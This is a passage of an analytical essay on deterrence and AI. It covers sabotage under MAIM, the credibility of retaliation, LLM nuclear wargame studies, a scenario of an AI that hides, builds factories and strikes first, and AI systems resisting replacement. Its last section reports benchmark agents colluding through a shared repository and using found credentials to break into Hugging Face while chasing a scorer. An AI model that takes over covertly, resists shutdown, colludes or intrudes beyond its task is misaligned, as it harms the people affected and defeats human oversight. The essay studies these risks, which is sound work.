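Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if no one had named the strategy. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to agree in advance on escalating responses that start with minor sabotage, to keep talking, and to avoid fortifying data centers in ways that would alarm others. Inspections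 could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

The reply is strongest against anyone who thinks that ignoring MAIM would make the race safe, but it doesn't establish that announcing threats of sabotage would make the race safer. Under the proposal, the leading country would also leave its most valuable projects open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might instead protect its data centers and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They admit this would be risky, but it would keep open the possibility of an American victory, which the United States would have to give up under MAIM.

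Delaney estimated how likely sabotage is to work against an American lead in AI. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence under American control to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

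Even then, the result might be only a pause. Either country could restart its program in secret, and each would have reason to do so first if it couldn't verify that the other had stopped. Delaney therefore recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja also see sabotage as a way to hold for some years until states can check on each other more reliably.

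## Would an attacked group, or the AI acting for it, carry out the threat?

If threats of sabotage fail to stop a rival, a weaker group has to fall back on the threat of retaliation. Its weapons may survive an attack, but someone has to decide to use them after the threat has failed to prevent that attack. Striking back would kill a great many people and restore nothing the group had lost. A rational and humane victim might therefore choose not to retaliate, and an attacker who expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

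In the break-even formula, this doubt lowers *c*, the threat's credibility. With the costs used earlier and a 50 percent chance of disarming B, A needs a prize of 102 to break even if it is sure that B would retaliate, but only 12 if it thinks the chance of retaliation is 10 percent.

Some victims would still gain by striking back. Suppose A and B each hold 40 units of resources, bystanders hold 20, and A destroys 90 percent of what B has. B keeps 4 of the remaining 64 units, or about 6 percent. If B then destroys 90 percent of A's resources, B's share rises to 4 of 28 units, or about 14 percent. A victim that cares only about its share therefore has a reason to retaliate, as long as the attacker can't respond by destroying what the victim has left. The threat is least credible when the victim cares about people, including those who live under the attacker's government.

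### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff, so it must actually intend to retaliate. That intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

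Kavka assumed that when so much harm is at stake, people should generally do whatever they expect to prevent the most of it. He drew some conclusions from this that sound absurd. It is right for the nation to intend to retaliate if attacked, even though retaliating would be wrong. Yet rational and good leaders can't form this intention, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they will have conclusive reasons not to do. Vengeful leaders could, so it might be right for good leaders to corrupt themselves, for instance through a re-education program that taught them to value revenge above innocent lives. They could avoid corrupting themselves by handing the weapons to people who already want revenge, or to machines that retaliate automatically.

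Many moralists reject the first step because they hold that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, even if the intention prevents a war. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence, though he doesn't accept it. Kavka answered that such an intention has effects separate from those of the act. If it deters the attack, nobody has to do the wrongful act.

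### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

In 1984 another philosopher, David Gauthier, argued that retaliation could be rational even when it did the victim no good. Suppose that B faces a 50 percent chance of an attack in which it would lose 100 units. A sincere threat would cut the chance to 5 percent, but B would lose another 20 units if it carried the threat out. On average, B loses 50 units without the threat and 6 with it (0.05 × 120). After an attack, though, B would be 20 units better off if it did not retaliate.

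MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's reasoning. A group can't rationally intend to do something irrational. Intending to retaliate is rational, because it makes the group better off on average. So retaliating must be rational too. Gauthier thought that people should choose the disposition that serves them best and then act on it, because someone who always takes the best action of the moment can't make a believable threat, and so does worse.

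MacIntosh reports an objection by Mark Vorobej that uses Gauthier's own standard. B's best disposition before an attack is to be ready to retaliate, but after an attack it is to refrain, since there is nothing left to deter. Someone who follows the best disposition should therefore switch. B can foresee this, so it can't sincerely make the threat.

Gauthier later gave up much of his defense of carrying out failed threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he proposed that it is rational to keep a commitment only if doing so leaves one better off than never having made it. Promises often pass this test. If two farmers agree to help with each other's harvest, the one who receives help first still comes out ahead after returning it. A threat that failed to deter an attack doesn't pass, because the victim has already suffered the attack and retaliating leaves it even worse off.

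Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. Suppose a group threatens modest sanctions in 100 small disputes. If 95 threats succeed and save it 1 unit each, while five fail and it loses 4 units carrying out each one, the policy gains 75 units. The group can therefore rationally carry out the five threats that failed. But no record of earlier successes could make up for carrying out a threat that brings disaster on the group. "A rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat," Gauthier concluded. On this account, a group could credibly threaten small punishments to stop a rival from taking its resources little by little, but it couldn't credibly threaten to annihilate a rival in response to its own annihilation.

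### What would a commander know?

Kavka and Gauthier discussed victims who know that retaliation is useless. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, thought that no real commander could know this. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country was left, how many people the fallout would kill or what weapons the enemy still had. A counterattack might destroy some of those weapons, stop the war or prevent the enemy from dominating the postwar world. It might also provoke another attack. The choice would be terrible, but retaliation could well be the right one.

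Lewis added that leaders who would retaliate only if it seemed right would still be frightening. The enemy couldn't be sure what they would do, and even a counterattack meant only to save lives would be terrible to suffer. This is probably the best answer to the credibility problem for today's nuclear states, because it doesn't require anyone to be irrational or wicked.

AI could weaken the argument by removing the ignorance it relies on. An AI system that combined satellite images, radio traffic and weather data might let B's president learn within minutes that nothing remained to save. An attacker that knew B had such a system could expect a humane president not to retaliate. But the system might instead show that a limited counterattack would help, so better information could raise or lower *c*.

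### Leaving the decision to chance, officers or machines

Strategists looked for ways to make a threat believable without relying on a leader to choose retaliation after an attack. Schelling's best-known suggestion was the threat that leaves something to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) illustrates it with his example of two climbers who share a rope. If one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe him, since both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, he might slip and pull them both down, so the other may give in to end the danger.

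Suppose A could gain 3 units by seizing some territory, and each side would lose 100 units in a nuclear war. B wouldn't start such a war over 3 units. But if B stations its forces so that an invasion would carry a 5 percent risk of accidental nuclear war, A's expected loss from invading is 5 units, which is more than it would gain. B runs the same risk if A invades anyway. Over ten such invasions, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 40 percent.

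Delegation works in a similar way. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. An attacker that killed the president could still face retaliation from officers who were angry, frightened or following instructions. But if 20 officers always had this authority, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, the total risk of a mistaken launch would be about 2 percent a year.

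The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. That officer, whom an attacker could not easily kill or persuade, still made the final decision.

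A fully automatic system would remove that officer and raise *c* almost to one, but nobody would be there to question a false alarm. Suppose that B faces a 2 percent yearly risk of attack when people control its weapons, and that automation would reduce this to 0.5 percent. If an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate one, automation makes B safer only if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points of accidental risk each year. Nobody has fought a war that would provide data for estimating this added risk or training the system. Software can also reflect its makers' fears. A Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike used selective data that tended to confirm what officials already believed, which contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983.

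Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Participants read either a vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat that Russian leaders would carry out themselves, or one that an automated system would carry out.

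Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and participants were more willing to give in to them. All three samples provided some evidence that automation strengthened a threat further, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought automation made accidents more likely, while members of Parliament did not. The experiment measured opinions about an imaginary crisis, so it can't show what a government would do. It does suggest a problem for groups that want to use automation purely for defense. The Russian threat in the scenario protected an invasion, so if automation can make a promise to retaliate believable, it can also make blackmail believable.

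### Programs that read each other

Game theory has a simpler version of the automatic threat. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and betrays otherwise. Neither player can then gain by switching to a different program, because the other's program would betray them.

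The same idea can make retaliation binding. In this illustration, A's program decides whether to attack and B's decides how to respond. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B would do nothing | B would retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A attacks** | 20, −50 | −80, −60 |

A person deciding for B after an attack would do nothing, since B would lose 60 by retaliating and only 50 by doing nothing. A would foresee this and attack. But suppose B submits a program whose only instruction is to retaliate if A attacks. If A's program reads this and picks whatever is best for A, it does not attack, and B loses nothing.

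An aggressor can use the same method. A could submit a program that attacks no matter what B's program contains. If B's program reads A's program and picks the best response for B, it does nothing, so A gains 20 and B loses 50. Neither side could then do better by changing only its own program. Reading each other's code makes threats binding, but it doesn't determine whose threat prevails.

Real AI systems are also much harder to predict than a few lines of code. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, and researchers can't work out from them what the model would do after a nuclear attack. A could test the model, but it couldn't reproduce a real attack, and the model might be able to tell a test from a war. A would also need to know that B had connected this model to its weapons, rather than one less likely to retaliate.

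B's leaders would want an off switch for the machine in case of a false alarm. But if they could also use it after a real attack, A would again be dealing with humane people who might decide that retaliation was pointless. B may also not want to show A the model, since A could search it for inputs that would stop it from retaliating. Superintelligent systems might solve these problems, as the essay on altruists and optimizers assumed, but its argument depends on a method of verification that nobody has yet demonstrated.

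### Racing to commit

Binding threats can also make both sides rush to commit themselves, a danger that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). If A learns that B has already committed itself to retaliate, A's best response is to give way. A therefore does better by committing itself to attack before it learns anything about B, and B has the same reason to commit early. If both do so, A attacks and B retaliates. In the table, A then loses 80 and B loses 60, which is the worst outcome for each.

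Greater intelligence may not prevent this, because the side that stops to think may lose the race. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a film that Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, the Soviet Union switches on its doomsday machine before telling anyone. An American general who doesn't know about the machine then orders his bombers to attack.

Two groups could reduce the danger by designing programs that accept a compromise whenever their commitments clash. But if group A knows that group B's program will compromise, A can commit to a more extreme demand and get a better deal. The groups would probably have to agree on the rules before either made any commitments, and a group that expected to commit first might refuse.

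### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has seen an AI decide whether to avenge a nuclear attack, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight countries over 14 turns. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US-China crisis.

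*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had chosen the action knew it was an accident.

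The table shows how many times each model reached a given level. The maximum is 14 because a model's game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or beyond | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars resulted from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats usually failed, with the other side de-escalating only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear step.

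GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it showed restraint, its opponents learned to expect this, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of those games, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, and an accident turned the campaign into full-scale war. Its opponent, Gemini, had studied its record and predicted a conventional attack. This supports the worry about verification, since even a rival that has watched an AI throughout a crisis may misjudge what it will do when circumstances change.

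The simulations are much weaker evidence of how often an AI would use nuclear weapons in reality. There were only 21 games, and deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behavior. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them fond of risk. People can be reckless in games as well. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games whose players included military officers and government officials. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

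Payne's games also mainly tested threats during a crisis, when both sides still had something to win. A leader whose country is already gone faces a different choice. The results show that the models' training didn't reliably stop them from using nuclear weapons in a game, but not whether an AI would retaliate when it had nothing left to gain.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have so far mostly said that people should make the final decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. He worried more that AI used in ordinary intelligence and planning could influence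 a president who didn't know a machine had shaped the advice.

The wording of these promises has since shifted. According to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a 2025 Chinese policy paper on arms control returned to a broader phrase about human control over "relevant weapon systems" and didn't explicitly mention nuclear ones. Saalman notes that it remains unclear what China means by human control. The United States promises human control over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional weapons, which could complicate rules for weapons that can carry either kind of warhead.

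Such promises reduce the risk that a machine will start a war by mistake. But governments that keep them cannot use a fully automatic system to make retaliation certain, so the threat again depends on a person who may decide, after an attack, that more killing would be pointless.

### When only one side has scruples

An AI that refuses to help with mass killing could weaken its owner's deterrent. Suppose B relies on AI to choose targets, guide its missiles and keep its communications working. If the AI won't do this for an attack on cities, B can't carry out its threat quickly, and perhaps not at all. A less scrupulous group doesn't have this limit. The strategy-stealing assumption then fails even if B matches its rival in resources and skill, because B's AI could work out the same threat but would refuse to carry it out.

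In a mild version of this in Payne's games, GPT-5.2's opponents judged it safe to escalate because they expected it to show restraint. But scruples can also protect a group. If A is confident that B's AI would never take part in a first strike, A has less reason to attack out of fear.

B could give the task to human officers or train a separate AI that was willing to do it. Training such an AI would be a version of Kavka's self-corruption, with the corruption in a machine instead of a leader. B would have to live alongside a system it had deliberately made willing to kill millions of people, and trust it never to act on that willingness because of a false alarm, in a civil conflict or against B's own citizens.

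A better reply is that retaliation need not target people. Lewis considered a counterattack aimed only at the enemy's unfired nuclear weapons. He thought the enemy would still fear losing them, because it would want them more than ever after making an enemy of the country it attacked. B could also threaten data centers, satellites and automated factories. An attacker that cares mainly about its future influence may value these more than its civilians, so B's scruples about harming people would do little to weaken its threat.

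A smaller threat can deter better than a larger one if the attacker finds it more believable. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B's AI would help destroy A's cities, a loss of 100 units, and a 90 percent chance that it would help destroy A's weapons and machines, a loss of 40. A's expected loss is then 10 units from the threat to its cities and 36 from the threat to its weapons and machines.

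But not every valuable target is far from people. Lewis conceded that even the most precise attack on Soviet missiles would have destroyed much more than the missiles. Destroying only isolated targets may also do too little damage to deter an attacker that wants a larger share. In the earlier case, A and B hold 40 units each and bystanders hold 20. If A destroys 90 percent of B's resources, and B retaliates by destroying only the 40 percent of A's that it can destroy without killing large numbers of people, A ends up with 24 of the remaining 48 units. Its share rises from 40 to 50 percent. To push it below 40 percent, B would have to destroy more than 60 percent of A's resources, and some of those would probably be in cities.

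## Can attackers be deterred when they are numerous, hidden or AI systems acting on their own?

The calculations so far have included only one attacker, A, whom B could identify and threaten. Cheap offense-dominant weapons could enable thousands of groups to attack B, and B might be unable to identify most of them. An AI system acting on its own might have no cities or citizens for B to threaten.

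### How the number of holders matters

Suppose that the threat of retaliation works very well, so that each holder of a weapon has only a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attacking anyway. If there are *n* holders and they act independently, the chance that nobody attacks in 50 years is

(1 − 0.0001)^(50n)

| Holders | Chance of no attack in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 9 | 96% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
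| 10,000 | practically zero |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. For 1,000 holders to have the same 96 percent chance of peace as these nine, each would have to be about 111 times less likely to attack, with a risk below one in a million per year.

Larger threats may not achieve this. Suppose nine tenths of each holder's risk comes from people who weigh gains against losses, and the rest from people who would attack whatever the consequences for themselves. Even if a severe enough threat deterred everyone in the first group, 1,000 holders would have only a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 years without an attack.

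Real holders also influence one another. A swift punishment might discourage others, while a spectacular attack might inspire imitators.

### Weapons anyone can use, and weapons that reward striking first

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) used the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so would harm them greatly. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

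Bostrom separated two dangers. In the first, which he called "easy nukes," anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. In the second, the weapon is harder to make but more destructive. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but he thought civilization would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions.

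In the second, "safe first strike," only a few powerful states have the weapons, but ordinary leaders have strong reasons to use them. Bostrom imagined a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, weapons were easy to destroy and launches were hard to detect. Whoever struck first would have survived almost unharmed.

Retaliation is a remedy for the second danger because it can deter any leader who weighs gains against losses. It does little about easy nukes because a few of the many people who have them won't care about retaliation. Bostrom's remedy for easy nukes is policing good enough to stop people before they act, which is a form of denial.

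The economist Robin Hanson was skeptical about the first danger. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. This is a fair objection to anyone who says the trend is already under way, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument requires only that one such weapon be possible.

### When the victim doesn't know who attacked

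Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. If B has a chance *a* of identifying A, the loss A expects from retaliation falls from *cD* to *acD*. Suppose A only wants to damage B and cannot disarm it. With the figures used earlier and a fully credible threat, A needs a gain of 101 to break even if B is certain to identify it, but only 6 if B has a 5 percent chance of doing so.

A would need the same gain of 6 if B always knew who had attacked but A had a 95 percent chance of destroying B's weapons first. Staying anonymous can therefore protect an attacker from retaliation as much as a disarming strike can, and B can't solve the problem of anonymity by hiding its submarines better.

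A ballistic missile reveals where it came from. A pathogen may spread for weeks before anyone notices, and a deliberate release may look like a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident. Years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and governments still disagree about its origin. A cyberattacker can work through hijacked machines in several other countries.

Attackers can also plant evidence against someone else, which is called a false flag. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but investigators eventually blamed Russian military intelligence. The United States charged several of the agency's officers more than two years after the attack.

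False accusations make restraint less rewarding. Suppose A thinks that a third group is about to attack B. If A joins in, it has a 60 percent chance of losing 100 units to retaliation. If A stays out, it still has a 20 percent chance of being blamed and losing the same amount. Staying out therefore saves A an average of only 40 units, instead of the 60 it would save if B never blamed it falsely. B could demand stronger evidence before retaliating, but it would then miss more real attackers.

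When groups destroy each other's resources, bystanders' shares of influence rise. A bystander that could carry out a false flag attack, hitting one group and framing another, might therefore gain far more than by attacking in its own name. The more reliably the victim retaliates, the better this works.

### The attacker's dilemma

B doesn't need to catch every attacker. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied how people who don't trust each other can compute something together. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone would follow the rules, though they might snoop, or that cheats would stop at nothing. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary falls between the two, because it is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught.

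Against such an adversary, a system needs only a high enough chance of exposing cheaters, which Aumann and Lindell called the deterrence factor, ε. In one of their methods, one party prepares several disguised copies of a calculation, and a second party chooses all but one to open and inspect. If the first party tampers with one of ten copies, the second catches it about 90 percent of the time.

Suppose that successful cheating is worth *G*, and that exposure costs the cheat *L* and cancels the gain. Cheating doesn't pay if

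ε ≥ G / (G + L)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, a 10 percent chance of exposure is enough.

Some security specialists extend this reasoning to large attacks and speak of an "attacker's dilemma." An attacker whose plan has many steps must stay hidden throughout, because the defender needs to notice only one step. This reverses the common saying that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If each step has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of exposure is 18 percent for a plan with 10 steps and 87 percent for one with 100. Accomplices add to the risk, since any of them might talk.

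If the risk of exposure rises with the size of an attack, large attacks may stop being worthwhile while small ones still are. Suppose an attack of size *s* brings in 10*s* if it stays secret. The chance of exposure is 10 percent for each unit of size, and exposure costs the attacker 50 as well as the gain. On average, the attacker makes

10s(1 − 0.1s) − 50(0.1s) = 5s − s²

Any attack larger than 5 is unprofitable, and an attack of size 2.5 is the most profitable. A sensible attacker would therefore choose a small attack, and B would have to double the penalty to 100 to make every size unprofitable. Otherwise B may be safe from a catastrophe but still lose its share of influence through repeated small attacks.

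The argument also assumes that large attacks require large operations. A nuclear weapons program employs thousands of people, but an attack with Bostrom's pathogen needs only five. If each person has a 2 percent chance per year of giving the plan away, a team of five has about a 90 percent chance of keeping it secret for a year. Attackers who use AI instead of accomplices may need even fewer people.

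### Threatening hosts and suppliers

If B can't find or frighten an attacker, it may still be able to threaten whoever shelters or supplies the attacker. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 because the Taliban government there had sheltered al-Qaeda. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush warned that he would hold it "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others.

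B then has to deter only a few governments, which have territory and power to lose. Suppose that the 1,000 holders in the first table live under ten governments, and that fear of B makes those governments stop 90 percent of attacks. The chance of no attack in 50 years rises from under 1 percent to 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of at least one attack.

The approach works best when attackers need something rare. Few countries can make highly enriched uranium, and its composition may help investigators trace its source. Attackers who use ordinary laboratory equipment, or an AI model that anyone can download, leave investigators much less to trace. The host must also be able to prevent the attack. Threatening a government that has lost control of its territory achieves little, and a government that expects to be punished however hard it tries to prevent attacks has no reason to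 try.

### An AI that hides and strikes first

AI systems could make attackers harder to find and harder to hurt. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers a future in which developers have learned to make artificial general intelligence follow orders, and more and more people control such systems. Sooner or later, one of these people tells their AI to hide and take over. The AI sets up automated factories that build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary. It improves its own intelligence, invents new weapons and attacks once one of them works.

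Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma that a growing number of players face only once. The first successful attack ends the game, so nobody can punish it in a later round. Herd argues that people who hope for peace wait too long, and "the only long-term prize goes to the most vicious."

In this scenario the orders come from a human, but an AI with its own goals could follow the same plan. If it hides well, its rivals won't know whom to threaten. If its factories are out of reach, it can rebuild after any retaliation. And if it strikes by surprise with a new weapon, its victims may have nothing left to retaliate with.

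The plan depends on secret growth, which may be difficult because factories need energy and raw materials and give off heat, and rocket launches are easy to see. A hidden AI would also start out small. If it started with a thousandth of its rivals' industrial capacity and doubled that capacity every six months while theirs doubled every year, it would need about ten years to catch up. It would never catch up if it grew only as fast as they did.

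But it may not need to catch up if a small factory can make a decisive weapon. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who reached similar conclusions and stated the conditions more precisely. The danger arises if AI-driven war favors the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if someone can develop the necessary weapons cheaply or quietly. If the weapons require large and visible projects, the attacker's dilemma applies again.

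Hiding can help peaceful groups too. They could put factories and weapons underground or in space, just as states put missiles on submarines, and these would survive a first strike. But they would still have trouble finding targets if the attacker had hidden its assets too. If both sides hide well, each can destroy only what the other leaves in the open, which for humans would include almost everyone they know but for an AI might be very little.

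Herd thought that a handful of AI systems under a few governments might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate. Herd mainly hoped that the first governments to control such systems would halt their spread and share the benefits widely. Halting the spread would keep the number of holders small, so there would not be thousands of them to deter.

### What humans need and an AI may not

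Humans need food, clean air and a tolerable climate. An AI with machines to maintain it might need none of these, so it could threaten to release a pathogen or ruin the climate without risking much itself. Humans couldn't make the same threat in return. As a last resort for a weak state, Goldstein and Salib propose a stockpile of bombs big enough to cause nuclear winter. That would deter a rival government far more than an AI with its own power plants.

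An AI is vulnerable too, because it needs electricity, cooling and advanced chips, which only a few factories in the world can make. Humans lived without these for most of their history, although billions would now suffer terribly if the power failed everywhere.

Threatening the chips and power supplies an AI needs is more promising than threatening its software. If an AI has stored copies of itself in 50 places and humans have an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, there is still a 92 percent chance that at least one copy survives. But a copy can do nothing without a computer to run on. The threat to hardware loses its force once the AI can make both chips and power supplies in places that humans can't reach.

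### Would an AI need people?

AI systems also depend on people to run power stations, mine metals and replace broken parts. If an AI killed everyone today, its hardware would eventually stop working. Deterrence by retaliation usually requires someone to identify the attacker, survive the attack and decide to strike back, but the AI would lose its hardware without any of this.

This protection lasts only while an AI's computers would fail before it could build robots to replace the human workers. Suppose the computers would keep running for five years without human help. Killing the workers would be suicidal if the robots would take eight years to build, but the AI could survive the loss if they would take three. It would only need to run enough of the economy to survive and rebuild.

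People could try to prolong the dependence by keeping humans in charge of critical infrastructure, controlling the supply of chips, or designing data centers that can't operate without human staff. But these measures cost money, and a country that automated everything might outgrow those that didn't.

An AI's dependence on human workers also protects human lives better than it protects human influence. The AI has a reason to keep the workers alive, but it might pay, deceive or coerce them into working for it. Humanity could then survive and still lose nearly all of its share of influence.

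Rival AI systems might provide longer-lasting protection. If one AI attacked, others could lose their share of influence, so they would have a reason to watch for attacks and punish them. They might even make binding threats to retaliate, though an aggressor could make binding threats too. Herd considers a loose coalition of AI systems that would watch everyone to stop new ones from spreading. Such a coalition protects people only if its members don't join the attacker, which may be hard to ensure if they are copies of it.

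### Giving AI systems something to lose

An AI that expects humans to shut it down whatever it does has little reason to fear punishment. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law creates this situation by treating an AI as its developer's property. If the AI shares only 40 percent of the developer's goals, the developer would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to act against it even sooner. The paper models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which betrayal means trying to disempower or destroy the other side.

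An example shows why threats add so little. Suppose an AI values pursuing its goals freely at 100 and being shut down at 0, and expects a 10 percent chance that humans will leave it running. Holding back is worth 10 to it, so it gains by attacking if its chance of winning is above 10 percent. Threatening to shut it down after a failed attack doesn't change this, because failure already counts as 0. If it could expect a peaceful future worth 60, it would gain by attacking only if its chance of winning were above 60 percent.

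Salib and Goldstein propose to create such a future by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They expect peace to come from many ordinary trades. People might provide computing power, for example, in exchange for a cure for cancer. Each trade makes both sides better off, and a war would end all future trades. They don't suggest a contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it.

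They doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough on its own. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and the right would help the AI only at humans' expense. A similar doubt applies to property rights, since a government that grants them can take them away, though trade at least gives people a continuing reason to leave them in place.

The incentive could weaken as AI systems improve, because they would be more likely to win a war and human work might become less valuable to them. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can remain worthwhile even if AI becomes better at every task, because people can do the less valuable jobs and free AI for the rest. But an AI might prefer to use the land and energy that keep people alive to run more copies of itself. A very patient AI might also accept a destructive war to eliminate its rivals permanently.

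Even if the proposal works, humans could lose influence in peacetime. AI systems that own property have a share of influence, and the human share will shrink if AI wealth grows faster than human wealth. Salib and Goldstein aim to prevent catastrophic violence, which is a different goal from keeping 99 percent of the world's resources in human hands.

Giving AI systems rights wouldn't necessarily remove the power to punish them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law on balancing rights, together with due process, would still let people switch off a dangerous AI that had rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline for a while without permanent harm. A court could therefore impose a short suspension for a minor offense. An AI with property and contracts would have a reason to avoid even a short suspension,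 and the threat of one would be much more credible than a threat of war.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

All of this assumes that an AI cares about its own future. In July 2026, AI agents that seemed to care mostly about a test score broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that required them to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

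OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

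METR used another AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and didn't check the results closely. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their work. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Twenty-one wanted to help their peers or the group. Some agents also ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result.

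Could a threat have stopped them? They already believed they faced one and took it seriously. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they thought the scorer would read their records and fail them for getting the flags in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

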